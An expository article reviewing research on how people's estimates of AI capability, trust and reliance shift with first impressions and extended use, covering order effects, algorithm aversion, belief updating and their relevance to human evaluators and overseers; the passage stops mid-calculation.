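# First Impressions, Extended Use and Human Judgments of AI Capability

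## What changes when people get to know a model

People's opinions of how good an AI model is change as they use it more. Someone who has tried a chatbot for ten minutes and a programmer who has worked with it for a year may disagree widely about what it can do. Long before chatbots existed, engineers and psychologists studied such shifts in people who worked with autopilots and factory controllers.

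Shifts in how people judge a model's capabilities matter for AI safety because much safety work depends on human judgment. Evaluators estimate what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone do harm. Red-teamers try to make a model fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. Overseers review, approve or interrupt what a model does after deployment. An overseer who overrates a model may let a bad action through, and an evaluator who underrates one may miss a dangerous ability. A person's exposure to a model is how much they have used or watched it, for how long and on what tasks.

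### Capability, reliability, trust and reliance

Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, and reliability is how dependably it does so in ordinary use. Two models can each get 75% of a set of tasks right but differ in reliability. Model A has a 75% chance on every task, so a second try at the same task may turn out differently. Model B always succeeds on the same three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averages the scores over all tasks. Model A gets 0.25 and model B gets 1. Yet A is arguably more capable, because with four independent tries and a user who recognises a right answer, it would solve more than 99% of the tasks, while B would still solve 75%. Rabanser and colleagues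 measured four dimensions of reliability in 15 models: consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability of failure, and the severity of the harm when something goes wrong. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that later work still builds on, treated a person's trust as an attitude and their reliance as a behaviour. Earlier writers had often failed to distinguish the two. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to failure. Reliance is acting on what the machine produces, which an observer can record. It usually follows trust, but it also depends on workload and confidence in one's own ability. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching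 it on takes more effort than it saves.

Software developers show how far these things can come apart. A coding assistant may be able to write a working program and still fail on the same request the next day, and a developer may distrust it and use it anyway. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used AI coding assistants or agents used them daily. But only 7% of respondents in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) trusted AI output for many tasks including important work decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work tasks. The largest group, 48%, trusted it when they could easily verify the output. That answer removes much of the apparent contradiction, since a developer who runs the tests can use code without trusting where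 it came from. (Daily use is also a loose measure of reliance. Some of those developers presumably throw away a good deal of what they get.)

Trust and use can move in opposite directions. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) found that trust in the tools fell over the same period. In 2026, according to the company, the share with some level of trust rose from 31% to 87%. The 2026 answer choices included conditional ones, such as trusting output that is easy to verify, so much of the increase may come from the wording.

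### The gap between estimate and performance

Lee and See called trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

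Nobody can subtract a success rate from a rating on a five-point scale of trust, so researchers who want to measure calibration ask people for a percentage. Write J(t) for the share of tasks that a person expects the model to get right at time t, and C(t) for the share it does get right when someone measures it. The gap is

G(t) = J(t) − C(t).

Calibration is good when the gap is near zero. The gap is positive when the person overrates the model and negative when they underrate it. Calibration drift is a change in the gap as exposure grows.

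C(t) and the judgment have to cover the same kind of tasks under the same conditions. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should compare estimates with its performance under good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and practice that bring out its best. An overseer who approves routine actions should compare them with the success rate in ordinary use, so two people can give quite different figures for the same model and both be right.

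Suppose a judge tries a model briefly and estimates that it gets 90% of tasks right, when its true rate is 75%. The gap is +15 points. Over the next 200 tasks, the judge sees a fair number of mistakes and lowers the estimate to 70%. By then, however, the developer has released an update that raises the true rate to 85%, so the gap is −15. The judge is as far off as before, but now underestimates the model. The gap has drifted 30 points, 20 because the judge lowered the estimate and 10 because the model improved. Either change alone would have made the estimate more accurate. The gap would have been −5 if the model had stayed at 75%, and +5 if the judge had kept the estimate at 90%.

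Even a judge who keeps a perfect tally can underestimate a model after an update. If the update comes halfway through the 200 tasks, the final tally will be about 80%, five points below the current rate, because half of the tasks were done by the old version.

A judge can also have a gap of zero and still judge a model poorly. If a model gets all arithmetic right and all legal citations wrong, and three quarters of its workload is arithmetic, a judge who expects 75% accuracy on every task has no overall gap but doesn't know which answers to check. This judge lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that differs between the functions of a machine. They also wanted temporal specificity, which is trust that follows changes in the machine's performance over time. The judge who missed the update lacks that.

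### How exposure changes a judgment

People have expectations of a model before they first use it. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation and separated learned trust from a person's general tendency to trust machines and from the effects of the situation, such as workload, risk and mood. Learned trust has an initial part, which comes from reputation and experience with similar systems, and a part that changes during use.

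People's general willingness to trust automation can considerably affect how capable they expect an AI to be. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to get the next answer right. Before seeing any of its answers on a task, participants gave estimates about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation.

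Once use begins, exposure can change the judgment in at least six ways:

- Evidence accumulates, so luck counts for less: for a model with a true rate of 75%, the typical sampling error is about 14 points after ten tasks and about 3 after 200.
- Novelty fades, and with it whatever part of the first ratings came from surprise or curiosity.
- People remember errors, sometimes for longer than the errors deserve, and may turn away from a system that still does better than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.
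- Checking lapses when a system has usually been right (complacency), so that the person notices fewer of its errors and may think better of it for no good reason.
- The person gets better at elicitation and obtains better work from an unchanged model.
- Standards rise, and an answer that impressed someone in the first week looks ordinary in the tenth.

These changes push judgments in different directions, so the length of someone's experience alone doesn't show whether they overrate or underrate a model. Growing skill at elicitation differs from the others because it changes the performance a person gets from the model as well as their opinion of it. If C(t) comes from a fixed test with fixed prompts, a skilled user's high estimate may look overconfident even though it accurately describes how the model performs for that user.

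People also tend to adjust their estimates slowly as they see new evidence. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift an estimate. If someone's opening estimate of 90% carries the weight of ten earlier observations, one wrong answer should lower it by 90/11, or about 8 points. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes, or some 4 points in this example. That fraction is rough, because the researchers inferred how firmly each person held the opening estimate from answers to hypothetical questions, and noise in those answers would by itself lower the measured rate. It is also an average over successes and errors, so people may still react more strongly to errors.

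Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. Every participant did all three tasks, and the assistant's scripted accuracy was 30% on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher tended to start the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher. Some carry-over may be sensible with a real model, since skill at one task can be a clue to skill at another, but it didn't help in this experiment.

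### Three ways to study the change

One way to test for order effects, which are differences that come from sequence alone, is to vary when a model makes its mistakes. Researchers script the model's answers and randomly assign people to see the mistakes either early or late. Both groups end up seeing the same record, so the order explains any difference in their final estimates. The mistakes must be identical, because missing an easy question probably lowers people's estimates more than missing a hard one. Biswas and colleagues, who had a different aim, scattered the errors at random and rotated their three tasks through all six possible orders so that no one sequence could skew their results.

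Such experiments are usually short, which can make their results misleading. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session with a median of 30 trials, gave participants no practice, and did not tell them the correct answers afterwards. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition, and only three of those ten looked at how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The studies were about joint performance rather than order effects, but the short format limits research on both. An early mistake that still affects people's judgment at trial 30 may no longer matter after a month of daily work, or it may lead them to stop using the AI before then.

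Researchers can instead follow the same people over weeks or months. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams that met with an AI teammate in five weekly sessions. The agent challenged hasty agreement in nine teams and encouraged quiet members to speak in the other eight. In the first week, teams with the encouraging agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did, but by the end they rated it higher.

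But the agent changed along with the students. The researchers reconfigured it after the first session and lost the third to a technical fault. Both kinds of team got the same changes, so they can still be compared with each other. The trend within either kind is harder to interpret, because the students were getting used to the agent while its configuration changed. Students rated the agent as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict these ratings, though 17 teams is a small sample for ruling out a modest link. If ratings follow behaviour this closely, researchers could easily mistake the effect of updating a commercial model halfway through a study for a change in its users' attitudes. The obvious safeguard is to run the same test on the model at every round of interviews, which gives C(t) alongside J(t).

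Dropout distorts long studies too. Suppose 50 users rate a model at 80 and another 50 rate it at 40, for an average of 60. If half of the dissatisfied users quit, the average rises to about 67 even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can guard against this by comparing each person's ratings only with their own earlier ones, and by reporting the last ratings of those who left.

The easiest method is to compare new and long-standing users at one point in time. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, did this with Claude conversations from one week of February 2026. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the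 choice of model, the type of use and the country. Model updates over the preceding months cannot explain the difference, because all the conversations come from the same week.

Self-selection might explain why experienced users got better results from Claude. People who signed up early may have been more technically skilled from the start, and those who got little out of Claude had six months to leave. Anthropic names both possibilities, as well as the possibility that people learn by doing, but a comparison at one moment cannot separate them. Claude also did the grading, so a few points of the difference could come from the way experienced users write. The data also don't include users' own estimates of what Claude can do, so they can't show whether users' opinions of it changed along with the performance they got.

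## Experiments on the first few answers people see

People who know a subject well may never come to trust a system that fails at the start, even if it does well afterward. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph came with a label from a simulated classifier and a highlighted patch that supposedly explained the choice. An entomologist on the team had written the labels, 19 of them right and 21 wrong. Participants saw either all the correct labels first or all the wrong ones first.

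The analysis covered 111 of the 116 participants. About half had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 7 after every five pictures, and at the end they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Nobody told them which labels were right.

The order of the answers made a large difference to the people who knew insects and no detectable difference to the novices. Experienced participants who saw the errors first had lower average trust and ended with lower estimates of the system's accuracy. Novices overestimated its accuracy in both orders. They often couldn't tell a wrong label from a right one, so they had no run of errors to remember. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might show the same order effect on a task where they can spot mistakes.

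Average trust exaggerates the order effect, though, because even someone who keeps a perfect tally would give different ratings along the way. After 20 pictures, the tally is 95% for a person who saw the correct labels first and 0% for a person who saw the wrong ones first. The two meet at 47.5% only after the last picture. Averaged over the eight points at which participants rated their trust, the tallies come to about 80% and 17%. The final estimate is a fairer test, since by then everyone had seen the same pictures, and among experienced participants it still differed by order. (On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order across all participants fell just short of statistical significance.)

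Between the first rating and the last, the tally falls by 52.5 points in one order and climbs by 47.5 in the other, and trust should have moved by the same amounts. The experienced participants' trust fell but hardly climbed. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had declined. Of the 27 who saw the errors first, only eight reported a rise, while 11 said they did not trust the system at all and five said their trust had gone down. One participant noticed the improvement but found the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous".

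A run of 21 errors followed by 19 correct answers is unnatural. An expert might reasonably suspect that someone had replaced the system halfway through, and would then put the chance of a correct answer on the next picture close to 100%. The experiment shows that a bad first impression can last, but the effect is probably smaller when a model's mistakes are spread out.

### Knowing a model's strengths and checking its work

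A bad first impression may also make people more careful. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for combinations of an action, an object and a location. This time the model was real. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the model recognised reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it often got wrong, such as pineapples. The 110 students analysed (of 116 recruited) started with either the model's strengths or its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind an answer and the model's confidence in what it had detected.

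Students who saw the model's strengths first later estimated more accurately how well it detected the things it was good at. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it on the same things and were less sure of their estimates. But the students who saw the strengths first got more of the kitchen rules wrong. Both effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in each.

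Estimates for the things the model was bad at did not differ by order. Nourani and colleagues suspect that many of these failures were hard to notice. A video the model missed appeared in a long list of non-matches, and few students would have watched every video in it.

They attribute the strengths-first students' extra errors to over-reliance: good early results led students to accept answers they should have checked. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how often students accepted a wrong answer from the model. The strengths-first students did report using the explanations more, but only half of the students had explanations, and neither the time spent nor the number of searches per rule differed by order. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the strengths-first students reached the rules that needed the most checking at the end of the session.

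Explanations had no significant effect on errors. In a separate test, students predicted whether the model would match video frames to a search. Students with explanations were right 59.9% of the time and those without were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the students with explanations were more confident in their predictions.

Whether people should see a model's strengths or weaknesses first therefore depends on their job. Seeing its strengths first would suit an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, while seeing its failures early might help an overseer who has to catch errors.

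Seeing failures early might also make people use a system too little. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, gave people a debugging exercise meant to teach them when to rely on an AI system. In their experiment with 234 people, participants relied on the system less, not more appropriately. They name seeing the system's weakness early as a possible cause.

### When late errors weigh more

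Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, also found that early errors did more harm than late ones. An early error lowered people's reliance on a predictive algorithm, while a late one lowered it only temporarily. Other experiments suggest the opposite.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators. Each person reviewed 14 images that a simulated classifier had labelled, and learned the right answer after each one. For most participants, the classifier made a single mistake, a false alarm about something harmless. It came at the start, at the end or at a random point, and a control group saw no mistake. In a preliminary study, 117 people had sorted possible false alarms into severe and minor ones. Participants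 rated their trust only after the last image, and the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were:

| | Error first | Error at random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Minor errors made almost no difference to trust wherever they came. A severe error at the end left trust lowest, and in the military scenario it was significantly lower than with no error or a minor one. Trust was 0.26 points lower after a severe error at the end than after the same kind of error at the start, but Freel and colleagues do not list this difference as significant. If the groups were about equal in size, it is slightly less than twice its standard error. The two control groups, which saw no errors, differed by 0.14 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a severe error lowers trust right after it happens,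 but weak evidence that an earlier one would have lowered it less.

Even a clear difference would have two possible explanations. Recent events may weigh more in memory, or a late mistake may have left the classifier no chance to recover. After an early mistake, it got 13 images in a row right. One participant who saw such a recovery wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Researchers could separate the explanations by asking for a second rating after ten more correct answers.

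The robot studies that Freel and colleagues review also have conflicting results. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) found that a failure at the end of a task lowered people's opinion of a robot more than one at the beginning or in the middle. Rossi and colleagues had found the opposite for severe errors in an emergency scenario. In an experiment by Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after getting advice from an algorithm, and their trust fell significantly after both early and late errors.

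A simple learning rule can produce either pattern from the same answers. Write b for a person's estimate that the model will get the next answer right, and f for the outcome of an answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After answer number t, the person moves some fraction w of the way from the old estimate towards the outcome:

b(t) = b(t−1) + w(t) × [f(t) − b(t−1)].

Bayes' rule, for a model with a fixed success rate, sets w(t) = 1/(n₀ + t), where n₀ is the number of earlier observations that the opening estimate is worth. Every answer then has the same weight in the end, so order makes no difference. With other fractions it does. Suppose someone starts at 70% and sees five right and five wrong answers:

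| How far each answer moves the estimate | Final estimate, right answers first | Final estimate, wrong answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with n₀ = 10 | 60% | 60% |
| Always a fifth of the way | 30% | 75% |
| A fifth, then a tenth, then a fifteenth, and so on | 72% | 50% |

Late answers count most when people keep adjusting their judgment in steps of the same size. Early answers count most when the steps shrink quickly, as they would for someone who forms a view and then stops paying attention. In 1992, the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn explained order effects with a similar model, which gives early and late evidence different weights. Constant steps can be reasonable when an AI has been updated, because answers from before the update deserve less weight.

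Early errors seem to do the most lasting damage to trust when there are many of them and the person can recognise them, as with the entomologists. Late errors seem to matter most when a single serious one comes just before the rating. Feedback after each answer may help trust recover from an early mistake, since it makes the later successes hard to overlook. But these experiments differ in the number and severity of errors, the feedback and the measure of trust, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the results.

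### From a few answers to a verdict on the whole model

First answers would matter less if people applied them only to similar questions. Instead, people draw conclusions about questions they have never seen the model answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way they do this the human generalization function and write it as

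b(x | x′, f).

Here f is a model, x′ is a question that someone has seen it answer, and x is another question. The person then believes the model will answer x correctly with probability b(x | x′, f). To measure this, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to get x right, showed them a model's response to x′, and asked again. The effect of seeing the response is b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

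They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates did not change, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs for which they would. It predicted changes fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People's generalisations are therefore regular enough to predict from the text of the questions.

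Wrong answers affected expectations more widely than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer to one would change what people expected on the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. The difficulty of the question also mattered. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly change what people expect on a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to.

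Earlier work by Raux and Dreyfuss also found that people gave lower accuracy estimates after an error on an easy question than after an error on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether people's use of a tool follows the same pattern. More errors reduced use, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce it significantly more than errors on hard tasks. People may think less of a tool that fails at an easy task but still find it worth using.

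Successes sometimes affect people's judgments more than failures do. In the six experiments of *Judging Robot Ability*, 2,660 people played a competitive game with a robot. Once they had a strong first impression, their stated opinions responded more to evidence of competence than to evidence against it. This is partly sensible if the question is about capability, because a single brilliant move shows that the robot can make one, while a failure is better evidence of how reliable it is.

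People also use their generalisations to decide where to use a model, and Vafa and colleagues show that this can make a better model perform worse. If h(x | f) is the share of a person's questions to model f that are question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model gets x right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then the model's success rate in use is the sum of h(x | f) × t(x) over all questions. A model that correctly answers every question another model does, and others too, can't score lower on a fixed test, but it can have a lower success rate in use because people may ask the two models different questions.

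Their example has one model that can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who soon learns the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets 100% right answers. The second model's user sees it solve multivariable problems and concludes that it can do all of mathematics. If this user asks equally many questions of all three kinds, only 67% of the answers are right. (The second user still gets more problems solved. With the same number of arithmetic questions, that user is worse off overall only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one gains.)

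Vafa and colleagues prove that when one model is at least as good as another on every question, such a reversal is possible unless either model gets everything right or everything wrong. An extreme example is when people use the weaker model only where it succeeds and the stronger one only where it fails. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice.

To find out, they compared people's predicted expectations with the results of eight models, including GPT-4, then the strongest of them. For each question, the score is

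y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's estimate. The score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. The weight α is larger when mistakes are costly. A person who uses a model only when it seems at least 50% likely to be right corresponds to α = 1, and one who demands 99% corresponds to α = 99. After rescaling to lie between 0 and 1, GPT-4's average score was the highest of the eight at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379).

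This reversal is weaker than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's score means that people would give it a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. For Alpaca, a much weaker model with the best score at that threshold (0.392), the figure is only a percentage point or two lower. The rescaling also removes the effect of how many mistakes a model makes, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer. The expectations are also BERT's predictions for 500 sampled pairs of questions rather than direct answers from people. The result still shows that people expected too much of each model on the questions it failed, and that a stronger model didn't fix this. All eight models are now long out of date, and expectations have probably changed too.

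### What people carry from one task to another

Part of the problem is that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected this even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their impressions from one task to the next. The 240 participants did ten trials on each task, 7,200 in all, and saw the right answer after each trial.

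Each 10-point increase in the final estimate on one task predicted a 3-point increase in the opening estimate on the next, or 4.3 points in a simpler regression that did not separate out stable differences between people. General optimism could produce some of this link, since a person who gives high estimates on one task will probably give high estimates on another. The assistant's accuracy on the previous task is better evidence because the researchers scripted it, so it did not depend on anyone's personality. It also predicted the next opening estimate, but only when the analysis left out participants' own final estimates. People apparently carried over their impression of the assistant's accuracy, which could differ from the record they had seen.

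Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. Some carry-over can be sensible with a real model, so the 3 points alone don't measure how far people went wrong.

Their benchmark for learning within a task, the Bayesian rule from the ten-answer example, is firmer because the assistant's accuracy was fixed and participants always learned whether it had been right. Participants moved about half as far as the rule prescribes, and this result held under different checks on the answers used to infer n₀. The fraction was 0.52 for the 3,430 updates that passed a strict check and 0.47 to 0.49 with looser checks.

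Slow updating only partly explains why estimates stay wrong. A person might start the grammar task with an estimate of 70%, give it as much weight as ten observations, and then see the assistant get three of ten answers right. Bayes' rule gives a final estimate of 50%, and someone who moves about half as far ends at about 60%. If the assistant's true rate is 30%, the second estimate is 30 points too high, with 20 points coming from holding the opening estimate so firmly and 10 from updating too slowly.

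Slow updating also creates hardly any order effect on its own. In the earlier example with five right and five wrong answers, a person who always takes half the Bayesian step ends at 65% if the right answers come first and 63% if they come last. The much larger differences among the entomologists need another explanation, such as a loss of interest in later evidence.

These estimates affected what participants did. In each trial, they could answer the question themselves or let the assistant do it. An estimate 10 points higher raised the odds of handing over the question by roughly 17 to 20%. Participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to hand it over. This supports Vafa and colleagues' assumption that people use a model where they expect it to succeed. It also suggests why a bad first impression could last longer outside the laboratory. Participants saw the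 assistant's answer even when they chose to work alone, but someone who stops asking a real model a certain kind of question never finds out that it would have been right.

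## Forecasting experiments: distrust after seeing an algorithm err

Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can put people off using it, even when their own mistakes are bigger. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five experiments with 2,367 participants and gave the effect its name. It is a form of learned distrust, which is trust lowered by seeing a system fail. The algorithms were simple statistical models rather than chatbots. That makes the results easier to interpret, because such a model's accuracy is easy to measure and doesn't change during the experiment.

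In the first experiment, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. For each past applicant, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Participants were randomly assigned to make 15 practice forecasts and learn the right answer after each one, to see the model make 15 forecasts, to do both, or to skip the practice as a control group. Everyone then made ten forecasts for money. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten, and each counted forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

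The model was the better bet. It missed by 22 percentile points on average and the participants by 27, so its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. In the largest experiment, 1,036 people estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. There the model missed by 4.3 ranks and the participants by 8.3. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the numbers who bet on the model:

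| What people had seen | Business students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model's forecasts lowered the share of participants who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the first task and 15 in the second. Seeing their own errors did not make people less willing to use their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had seen the model do better on average. Even this group chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

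Pride in one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. The size of the effect is less certain. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline experiment to repeat a smaller one because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

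### Better estimates, worse choices

Seeing the model's errors made some beliefs about it more accurate. In the first experiment, the control group thought that the model came within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while people who had watched it said 28%. The true figure, inferred from the model's earnings, was about 18%.

The trouble was that people overrated themselves too, and seeing their own errors corrected this less. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts put the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, when the true figure for participants was about 14%. On average they still ranked the model first, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. (They gave these estimates after making the paid forecasts, so the estimates may differ from what they believed when they chose.)

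The confidence ratings help explain this. People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in themselves. Those who had seen it were about equally confident in both, and most people with equal confidence chose the human forecasts. When people must choose one or the other, a modest loss of confidence can reverse their choice. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

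In the airline experiment, seeing the model perform made one belief about it more accurate and another less accurate. The model ranked six of the 50 states perfectly. The control group expected 30, and participants who had seen it perform expected 15 or 16. The control group also estimated that the model missed by 5.1 ranks on average, which was close to the truth, while participants who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated 6.5.

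### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. They measured this with

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses that a person weighs 140 pounds, hears 160 and changes the guess to 149 has moved 45% of the way to the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.45. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and all got the same nearly perfect advice. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. Both descriptions were true, since the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came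 from an algorithm when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one person would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction, on average they expected people to give more weight to advice from other people.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm perform, and Dietvorst's control groups, who hadn't either, also tended to prefer the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's airline task without showing the algorithm's record, 66% of people chose the algorithm over their own estimate, and 88% chose it over another participant's.

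The difference between 66% and 88% suggests another difference between the designs. Most of Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and themselves, while most of Logg's got advice from a single outside source, which the researchers described as either an algorithm or other people. People generally give too little weight to anyone's advice, so a study that makes participants choose between an algorithm and their own judgment will find more apparent aversion to algorithms.

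People who prefer algorithmic advice may still use too little of it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one random person's guess and the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the single guess about half the weight and the average nearly all of it. They actually gave the single guess a weight of 0.24 and the average 0.34. Participants therefore showed appreciation for the algorithm relative to human advice, but still gave it far less weight than its accuracy warranted.

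Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from the algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants, who gave it more weight. The two groups differed in many ways besides expertise, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts will make better use of a model.

### Later studies and generative AI

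Two large reviews of experiments suggest that people have no fixed attitude to algorithms. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion depended strongly on the context and on how researchers studied it. The other review, described by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and the task did not call for a personal approach. Seeing an AI make errors might turn people against it by lowering their opinion of its capability.

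Evidence on what happens after an error is mixed. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, gave people a series of forecasting tasks with an adviser that was good overall but sometimes gave bad advice. They found no aversion right after the bad advice, and people seemed to appreciate the algorithm more over time. With only 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally rose as people saw that the AI was accurate, but fell after a task on which they had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they had. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet less on the AI after it had given wrong answers with high confidence, and their bets stayed lower.

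With generative AI, people may even react too little to additional errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules made it best to bid exactly what that chance was worth. Someone who expected the tool to do as well as it had in the demonstration should therefore have bid 50 cents times its success rate:

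| Errors in ten diagrams | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The value of a try fell by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents. All the bids were low, which may be because participants distrusted the tool, disliked risk or doubted the prompts they had to write themselves. The experiment had no group that saw a perfect record, so it can't show how much harm the first error did. Nobody had to choose between the tool and a person, so it is not a direct test of algorithm aversion.

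### Why distrust can last without a mistake in reasoning

Outside the laboratory, someone who loses faith in a system usually stops using it, and so gets no more evidence about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

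Suppose a model gets 70% of tasks right, and each user judges it by a simple tally of successes. After two tasks, 49% of users have seen two successes and estimate 100%, 42% have seen one and estimate 50%, and 9% (0.3 × 0.3) have seen none and estimate 0%. The average estimate is

0.49 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% + 0.09 × 0% = 70%,

which is exactly right. Now suppose that the users who saw two failures quit, and everyone else carries on until they know the true rate. The estimates of 100% come down to 70%, and the estimates of 50% rise to 70%. The estimates of 0% never change, because those users have left. The average belief is then

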